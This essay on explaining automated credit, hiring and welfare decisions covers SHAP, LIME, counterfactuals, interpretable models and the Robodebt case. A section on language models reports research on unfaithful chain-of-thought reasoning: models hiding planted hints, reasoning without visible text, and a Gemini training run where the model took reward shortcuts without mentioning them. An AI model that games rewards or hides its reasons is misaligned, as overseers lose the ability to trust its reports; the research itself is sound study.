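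For the refused applicant, a simplified version of LIME uses only the four cases in the table. Suppose that her own case gets a weight of 1, the two cases with one problem corrected get ½ each, and the case with both corrected gets ¼. The best-fitting linear model then assigns −20 to low income and −15 to high debt. These add up to −35 rather than the true difference of −30, which LIME's figures do not have to match. If the weights fall off more steeply, the figures approach −25 and −20, the true effects of correcting one problem and leaving the other. The analyst chooses how much resemblance to her case counts, and the reported reasons change with that choice.

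### Counterfactuals as a search for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for the applicant closest to the real one whom the model would have approved. If *f* is the model, *x* the applicant's data, *t* the cut-off and *d* a measure of distance, the program solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

The bank should also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

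The hard part is choosing *d*, because income and debt have no common unit. Suppose the model counts income below €2,000 a month as low and debt above €6,000 as high, and the applicant earns €1,800 and owes €8,000. She needs either €200 more a month or €2,000 less debt. A common approach is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ. If they typically differ by €500 in income and €8,000 in debt, the changes come to 0.4 and 0.25, so the program reports the debt change because it is smaller. An applicant with no savings who could take an extra shift would rather be told about the income change.

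Rudin makes the general objection that the useful counterfactual is the one easiest for the applicant to act on, but the lender does not know how hard each change would be for her, and that may shift once she starts. The lender can reduce the problem by giving several counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the model can confirm each one by running the changed application, whereas attributions cannot be confirmed this way. This makes the CJEU's suggestion of counterfactuals in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* fairly practical.

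### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaved for a given applicant. Researchers have no independent record of why a complicated model produced a score, so they test explanations by changing the inputs and observing how the score responds. Two widely used tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the comprehensiveness test, they remove the inputs that the explanation names as reasons, and the score should change a lot. In the sufficiency test, they keep only those inputs, and the score should stay about the same.

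These tests can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with a risk score, where higher is worse. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments always add 3, and recent credit inquiries always add 2.5. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5. The lender can name two reasons.

| Reasons named | Fall in risk score when both are removed | Risk score when only these two remain |
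|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and short history | 7 | 3 |

Removing the two reasons in the notice that lists the short history lowers the score further, so that notice is more faithful as measured by comprehensiveness. The notice that lists the inquiries is better as measured by sufficiency, because its two reasons alone account for more of the score.

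Shapley shares would also rank missed payments and inquiries higher. The formula gives history and credit use 2 points each of their joint 4, which puts them at the bottom of the list. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than any other single correction. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the credit use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

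Another test, infidelity, measures how well an explanation's numbers predict changes in the score. In the example with income and debt, correcting debt alone would add 20 points, but the Shapley shares predict 12.5 and LIME predicts 15. LIME is also closer for income alone, but when both are corrected, the Shapley shares are exact and LIME overshoots by 5. Averaged over the three corrections, the squared error is 37.5 for the Shapley shares and 25 for LIME. A tester who only corrected both problems at once would rank the Shapley shares higher.

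Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such tests and conclude that they measure different things, because an explanation can be understood in different ways. "These were the main reasons" might mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they would have been enough to cause it. An auditor should therefore choose the test that fits the explanation's purpose, and a report that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" means little unless it names the test. Removing or replacing inputs one by one can also produce impossible profiles, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's behaviour on them may be irrelevant to real applicants.

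*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that false explanations can score highly under evaluation methods, so a good test result does not guarantee that an explanation is true. According to Popoola and Sheppard, researchers have also shown that a biased model can be made to produce explanations that look harmless.

### How often explanations disagree

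In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the first systematic study of disagreement between explanation methods, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whose risk of reoffending had been rated by COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. For a neural network trained on this data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty facts about each.

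Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of these explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers. In 68% of the responses, people judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they would resolve the disagreement, most used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. In one example, a neural network trained on the German loan data refuses an applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three factors. Another run on the same model and applicant gives her savings, her current account and her credit history. The difference comes from random sampling, mainly of the background group.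 Across four datasets and several types of model, reruns often changed the top-ranked factors, even for predictions made with high confidence.

Patel's results are more reassuring about rankings. He trained a model on US census data to predict who earned over 50,000 dollars a year, and explained its predictions for 120 people. He then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model. Depending on the bands, age's SHAP share changed substantially for 45% to 94% of people, although their predicted class stayed the same. But the order of the factors barely changed, and the top three were typically identical. Using age bands would therefore often have changed the percentages quoted in a letter explaining a prediction, but mostly not the order of the reasons.

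The two studies are compatible because Patel used the same random draws before and after changing the ages, so his comparison of rankings leaves out the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured. In his reruns, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable, on synthetic data.

A bank can deal with much of this by running the explanation several times, with a larger background group, and checking that the stated reasons stay the same. This takes little computing time per letter. One of the larger experiments by Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. Fixing the random seed takes even less time, but it only makes the bank repeat the same arbitrary list of reasons.

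Repeating the calculation cannot remove disagreement between explanations that comes from the models themselves. Several models can be almost equally accurate and still rely on different facts, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. For example, if older applicants tend to have been in their jobs longer, one model may rely on age and another on job tenure, and both may predict equally well. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) cites a "Rashomon quartet" of four models that perform almost identically on the same synthetic data but have very different explanations.

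Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained their models with new random seeds and when they only reran SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 records, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two with about 45,000 records. A small lender that refits its model every quarter could therefore refuse the same applicant twice and give different reasons, each accurate for the model used at the time.

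### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from these problems, which is that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. The argument has four premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is always wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, one could throw the model away and use the explanation.
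2. In high-stakes decisions, occasional errors undermine all the explanations. If one in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, people can't rely on any of them.
3. Black boxes make mistakes harder to find and are hard to combine with information that the model lacks.
4. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate.

The first premise is a strong objection to explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. Even a close imitation can give the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in US data, so a second model that uses race might reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would be that the person is black, although the original model never used race.

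The premise applies less well to counterfactuals. "With €2,500 of card debt we would have approved the loan" describes one run of the model, and it can be exactly true without describing the rest. Exact Shapley shares don't imitate the model either, but they omit the interactions that an applicant may most need to know about. Rudin would rather call such outputs "summary statistics" than explanations, which seems fair. The second premise is also weaker here, because a bank can check a counterfactual before sending it.

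On the third premise, Rudin points out that COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one error. This is really an argument for using few inputs, because a points card with 130 lines would have the same problem, whereas a defendant could check a five-line card herself.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

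The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a bank would have little reason to keep an opaque model that predicts no better than an interpretable one. Rudin's best-known evidence is a model with three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences, which was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is limited evidence, because COMPAS may be a poor predictor that a better black box would beat. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. An additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on the data.

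Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. When the data allow many different models of similar accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Here the Rashomon effect is an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that people understand best. Whether such a simple model exists for any particular dataset remains a conjecture, and the lender's choice among equally accurate models still determines which reasons applicants hear.

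Older comparisons mostly supported a weaker form of the premise. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. For a lender with millions of customers, the difference could be worth a lot of money.

Newer interpretable models have narrowed the accuracy gap with less interpretable ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on twenty datasets. Across 68,500 model runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

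How much predictive performance a lender loses by using an interpretable model depends heavily on which one it tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a single decision tree 0.844, the paper's own interpretable neural network 0.878 and XGBoost 0.942. The gap between XGBoost and the best interpretable model was 0.064 on that dataset and at most 0.02 on each of the other six.

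The new network was the best interpretable model on six of the seven, but Rudin warns that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. It is also doubtful that a loan officer could follow the network. The models in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) base each prediction on similar past cases and show how much each case counted. A loan officer could see which past borrowers the model had relied on, but a neural network still determines which borrowers count as similar. Over 55 datasets, these models averaged 82.8% to 82.9% accuracy, against 83.3% for the strongest opaque version of the same system, a difference of about 500 more errors in every 100,000 decisions.

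*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. So a bank that finds logistic regression less accurate than its black-box model can't conclude that interpretable models in general are less accurate, because another interpretable method might do better on its data.

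For credit scoring, the evidence suggests that using an interpretable model usually sacrifices little accuracy and sometimes none, but it does not rule out a loss in every case, so each lender would have to measure the difference on its own data. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal of hers would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. None of the laws on explanations described so far requires either. The milder rule looks easy to justify, since it would take some of the lenders' analysts' time and would let regulators see how much accuracy the black box adds.

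### Explanation cards

For lenders that keep using black-box models, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a statement of what people can and cannot conclude from an explanation. The paper starts with how applicants read counterfactual explanations. A bank refuses a 32-year-old a loan and tells her to raise her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She saves 5,000 dollars a year and applies again at 34, assuming that a balance above 14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false even though the bank's statement was correct.

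One sample card is based on a decision tree trained on old German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, the same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. To write the card, the provider needs access to the model to examine how it behaves in cases close to the applicant's and close to the suggested change. The card also reveals a little more about the model.

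Günther and colleagues designed a separate card for SHAP, using a model that predicts heart disease. A doctor who sees that age has a negative share for a 43-year-old patient and a share of about zero for 53-year-olds may infer that the model would rate this patient as riskier if he were older. In one of their examples, the patient's predicted risk instead fell when they raised his age, because the shares of other factors also changed. The card shows how much the prediction actually changes with age among similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor should not read the shares in this way.

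The proposal could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act, and banks could use the cards when they write explanations under Article 86. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards or make fewer mistakes with them. A card can also discourage applicants, for instance if its advice holds only while nothing else in their lives changes, and it describes only the current model. A card for Ms Moreau would have to state whether €2,500 of card debt is still low enough if she changes jobs. It would also have to state how long the bank will honour that answer, since refitting the model could change the figure before she has paid off the debt.

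## Whether a language model's account of itself counts as an explanation

A lender can test a scoring model by changing one number and running it again. A language model reads free text instead of a fixed list of inputs, and it will also write a fluent answer when asked for its reasons. Suppose a warehouse company uses a language model to screen applications for a shift supervisor's job. The model rejects Mr Haddad, and when the recruiter asks why, it writes that he lacks leadership experience. The recruiter could paste that answer into a letter even though it may not be true.

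### Reasons, reasoning text and internal computation

The model wrote the sentence about leadership after the decision, using the application, the result and the recruiter's question. Such a sentence need not match whatever produced the rejection. A model can even justify a decision it never made. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five language models 80 short cases from hiring, medical triage, credit and law, each with the outcome already fixed, and asked for reasons. Veldanda then asked for reasons for the opposite outcome in the same cases. The models gave those too, except in four instances where technical errors prevented it.

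Many newer models also write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has a better claim to be an explanation because it comes first and can influence the answer. But a model may not need it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models did it with problems that would take about 6. Rejecting a job application is probably easier than that, so the written reasoning about Mr Haddad could have had no effect on the decision.

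An internal computation underlies both texts, made up of the billions of arithmetic operations that turn the application into an output. This computation determined the result, but nobody can read it directly.

### Testing stated reasons with a planted hint

To test a language model's stated reasons, researchers can plant a reason and check whether the text mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

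1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The AI company Anthropic reported running this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In that test, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail was not evidence that an account was faithful.

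Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table shows results for five of the twelve models. The first two columns of figures come from two methods of judging the reasoning text, and the last column comes from a rougher keyword search of the final answers.

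| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Same, judged by keywords and a panel of models | Final answer mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and about 75% in the other. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Qwen3.5-27B looks almost perfectly faithful if mentioning a keyword is enough, but much less so if the text must show that the answer depended on the hint. A text can mention the professor's opinion and then argue from chemistry, without stating that the opinion determined the answer. As with scoring models, a faithfulness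 figure means little without the details of the test.

The last column matters most for Mr Haddad. A keyword search across the twelve models found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that shows applicants only the final answer would usually leave out the hint, even where the model had included it in its reasoning.

Young also found that models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure. When the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, only 35.5% of the texts acknowledged it, compared with 79.4% when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In recruitment, the nearest equivalent might be a note on file from a manager that a candidate "seems right for us". If the pattern carries over, such a note could decide the outcome without appearing in the stated reasons.

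The test can both overstate and understate how often a model's text leaves out what influenced its answer. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some switches may have been due to chance, and in those cases omitting the hint concealed nothing. A text that acknowledges a planted hint may still leave out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without added hints. Models that reason before answering did better, but they were not entirely faithful either.

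Hints mainly catch reasoning that a model makes up to fit an answer it has already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two other ways in which reasoning text can mislead:

- The model may need to produce the text in order to compute its answer, although the words do not describe the computation. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering parts of the text and checking how the answer changes.
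- The text may carry information in its exact choice of words that a human reader cannot see. Researchers reword it without changing the meaning, and a fall in performance suggests that the wording itself was doing some of the work.

Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports a full set of these tests. OpenAI's documentation suggests that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. So an employer who buys access to a new model cannot assume that its stated reasons are more reliable than an older model's.

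### How much a model's explanation helps to predict it

A partly unfaithful explanation may still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including one on which employees are likely to leave their jobs. Eighteen language models decided the first case in each pair and explained the decision. Five other models then predicted the decision in the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

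$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the predictors' accuracy. If they are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 25%. The eighteen models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also improved accuracy more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack.

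This is better than older results. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that people found such explanations very convincing, but that this did not correlate with how well the explanations helped them predict the model. Still, a gain of 37% means that most of the predictors' mistakes remain. All five predictors got the second case wrong after reading about 7% of the leading models' explanations.

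In one of these cases, a car could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Running the swapped case exposed a problem that nobody could have found by reading the first explanation. This example is not typical. In the dataset on predicting income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex or race made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, not that they hide social bias.

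### What happened when training penalised candid reasoning

If reasoning text sometimes reveals bad reasons, a developer might be tempted to train the model not to write them. Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means exploiting a flaw in how training scores the work instead of doing the task.

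Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures. During training, language about such shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features typical of them became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these typical features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

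This was a small run, not part of any released model, and it is not direct evidence about hiring. But Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the model's silence about shortcuts in the small run.

The result shows a risk in regulating explanations. Suppose a regulator inspects screening systems by reading their reasoning texts and fines companies whose texts mention an applicant's age. Providers would then have a reason to train their models until the texts no longer mention age, and the regulator could not tell from the texts whether age still affected the decisions. Even without such training, a provider that compares several versions of a model and releases the one that mentions age least would be selecting for the same omission,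 though with weaker pressure.

A regulator cannot ignore a reasoning text that says an applicant is too old. It can treat the text as a reason to investigate and base the penalty on what the system does, such as whether decisions change when a tester alters only the age. A provider cannot pass that test by rewording the text. It also helps to keep the reasoning text separate from the letter to the applicant. The company can edit the letter freely for tone and clarity, as long as nobody trains the model to make its reasoning look good.

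### Unequal explanations for the same decision

Explanations can also differ between people who get the same decision. In Veldanda's study, each case came in two versions that differed only in a name or another sign of the person's sex, race, age or religion. Running five models on 80 cases produced 400 pairs of explanations. Paired explanations differed in length by about 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. The average gap was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and less than 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

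Veldanda reports overwhelming statistical significance for differences in length, tone, hedging and reading level, but this means less than it seems to because the test used the size of each difference regardless of direction. A size can't be negative, so almost any variation in wording will count as a difference above zero. Veldanda also compared only names from different groups, so we don't know whether replacing one Christian man's name with another's would change the text by 30 words too.

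The comparisons that show which group received more are more informative. Explanations to women were on average 17 words longer than those to men and gave more distinct reasons. Explanations to people with Muslim names gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those to people with Christian names. No difference by race was clear. Four of the 25 such comparisons passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. The religion figures rest on only eight cases, and no human readers rated the texts. So the study gives good evidence that some models' explanations vary a lot for no good reason, and tentative evidence about which groups are disadvantaged.

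Veldanda tried to reduce these differences by instructing the two models with the largest ones either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone an equally full explanation. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or style. Under the first instruction, Qwen3's average gap in length grew from 74 words to 101, although that increase could be due to chance. An employer would probably do better with a fixed form with the same headings for every applicant, which leaves the model little room to vary. This would make the letters more equal without making the reasons in them more accurate.

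### What researchers can read from inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by examining its internal computation. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to detect whether the model's internal state contains a particular piece of information. Young cites work in which internal states contained information, missing from the written reasoning, about whether an answer was correct. A probe might similarly show that a screening model has inferred Mr Haddad's age from his graduation year.

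Finding the applicant's age in the model's internal state would not prove discrimination, because a model can represent a fact without using it. To test whether the model used the age, a researcher can remove it from that state, let the computation continue and see whether the result changes. If the rejection becomes an invitation, that is much stronger evidence than anything the model writes. It is still not conclusive, because the part of the state that represents age may also represent length of experience, which an employer may legitimately consider.

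Researchers can also trace several steps of a computation. In 2025 a team at Anthropic followed how one of its smaller models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer's rough size while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The team reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and then only for part of the computation. A judgement on a four-page application involves many more considerations than a sum, and they are harder to name.

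For a single decision, interpretability can sometimes confirm or undermine a specific suspicion. It cannot give Mr Haddad a complete list of reasons with their weights, and failing to find evidence that his age affected the decision does not show that it played no part. The warehouse company may not be able to use these methods at all, because they require access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet does not get. Davies and Bearman note that even the raw reasoning text may be unavailable, since developers worry that rivals could train their own models on it. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, which would help an investigator more than an applicant.

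### What an operator can truthfully offer

The company can start with what it knows without asking the model, which includes the instructions it gave and the information the model received, such as any recruiter's notes that Mr Haddad never saw. If it instructed the model to prefer candidates with uninterrupted employment, that instruction may explain more than any account the model could write, and the company has to defend that choice.

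It can then run the application again with changes. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so one run per version is not enough. Suppose the company runs each version 100 times and gets these invented results:

| Version of the application | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 88 |
| With two more years as a team leader | 84 |
| Without the 14-month gap in employment | 35 |
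| With a woman's first name | 86 |

The model had written that he lacked leadership experience, but adding some to his application hardly helps, while removing the gap makes a large difference. The company should tell him about the gap and admit that his unchanged application got through in 12 of 100 runs, so if the company ran it only once, his rejection was partly bad luck.

The figures for the woman's name don't rule out sex discrimination by the system. With 100 runs per version, the difference between two rates near 88% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. A bias might also affect other applicants more than him. The company can't remove the gap in his employment without putting something in its place. If it extends his previous job by 14 months, it also adds experience, so it should try several replacements before blaming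 the gap. The runs also cover only the changes that somebody thought to make.

Finally, the company can have a person make the decision. A recruiter can give the applicant reasons of her own if she reads his application before seeing the model's result, compares it with the published requirements and writes down why he falls short. People misjudge their own motives too, so her reasons may not be the whole truth. But he can question her about them, and she can change her mind and invite him to an interview. If she only signs the model's paragraph about leadership, he still gets a reason that the company's own runs of the model contradict.

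## What explanations do for the people who receive them

The usual argument for explaining a decision to the person it affects is that she can then contest it if it is wrong. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. She knows that a system helped to make the decision.
2. The explanation is true.
3. She understands it well enough to find a mistake.
4. She has somewhere to object, and enough time to do so.
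5. Whoever reviews her objection can change the result, and does so when she is right.

If each of these five held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 33%. A separate argument for explanations is that they help staff catch a system's errors before anyone has to object. Researchers have tested this argument in many controlled experiments, whereas the evidence on contesting decisions comes mostly from court cases and inquiries.

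### From an explanation to an objection

People can't ask about an AI system they don't know about. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. In the EU, the GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system covered by Annex III helps make decisions about them.

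She can rarely check for herself whether the explanation is true, for the reasons given in the sections on scoring models and language models. Whether she understands it depends partly on how much it contains. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to work with a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its estimates. Those who saw two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw eight were worst, behind even those who saw none.

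Understanding the refusal doesn't give Ms Moreau grounds to object to it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, in which the person accepts that the decision was correct and tries to get a different one. The counterfactual in her letter, that she would have got the loan with €2,500 of card debt, helps with recourse, but to contest the refusal she needs the list of facts. Even if she proves that the missed phone bill was somebody else's, her estimate falls only to 7%, and the bank still refuses her.

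To win, she might have to show that the model overestimates the risk for people who have recently changed jobs, and nothing in the letter would help her do that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that an error can originate outside the model's internal logic. It also notes that information other than explanations, such as the uncertainty of the model's prediction about her, can help her case.

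In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tried to measure how much access to evidence matters, using 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the 120 cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some evidence of how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. These figures probably exaggerate the value of access. Stewart coded every case alone and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases anyway. Six claimants had full access and still lost, all against online platforms that US law shields from liability.

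In one of the successful cases, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government claim that its software rejected older applicants. According to the government's complaint, one applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview, so she found the discrimination without any explanation. Stewart proposes a right to run such tests, which would let people check whether changing the inputs changes the result, without seeing inside the model.

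### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the contestation argument because its calculation was so simple. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme involved no machine learning, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the later Royal Commission, which described "a system of business rules" that could not depart from defined actions.

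The program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. This gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. In an example with invented figures, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. He earns nothing while he is on the benefit, so he is entitled to all of it. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which cuts his entitlement to A$125. The program calculates a debt of A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525, when he owes nothing.

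Anyone could have followed this calculation, but the letters did not explain the basis of the debts (University of Technology Sydney, 2023). A clear letter would have let the man see that the calculation ignored his months without work, but not that averaging was unlawful. To work that out, he would have needed to know the income rules in the Social Security Act, or have a lawyer who did. The Royal Commission found that the scheme broke those rules, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024).

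About 70,000 people did not respond to the letters, according to Carney (2020), a law professor who had ruled on some of the debts as a tribunal member. Those who did appeal often won. *Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, an article in the left-wing newspaper Green Left, gives figures for 2,699 appeals against welfare debts in a period that included the scheme's early months. The tribunal set aside 960 of the debts and varied another 132, about 40% in total, though not all of them were Robodebt cases. These figures are rough, but there is little data on how many people use rights to explanation or appeal.

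The tribunal also understood the problem. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, while it accepted averaging in 114. The department did not appeal the adverse rulings by Carney and others, and it kept averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a judge who later wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

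So the reviewers could cancel one person's debt, but they could not stop the department from sending the same letter to the next person. A class action achieved much more. The government settled it in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Total redress is about A$2.4 billion, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*. The Royal Commission recommended that the government give those affected plain-language explanations and also make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Those experts could have compared the averaging rule with the Act before the first letter went out.

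### Whether explanations help staff to catch errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also asked their participants to estimate each flat's price themselves, with the model's estimate in front of them. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the bathroom weight that caused the error was on their screens. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. There was no such difference for a less unusual flat with two bathrooms.

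The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the last one, they told some participants that the flat was unusual, and the gap between those who saw the weights and those who did not essentially disappeared. The weights seem to have given people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

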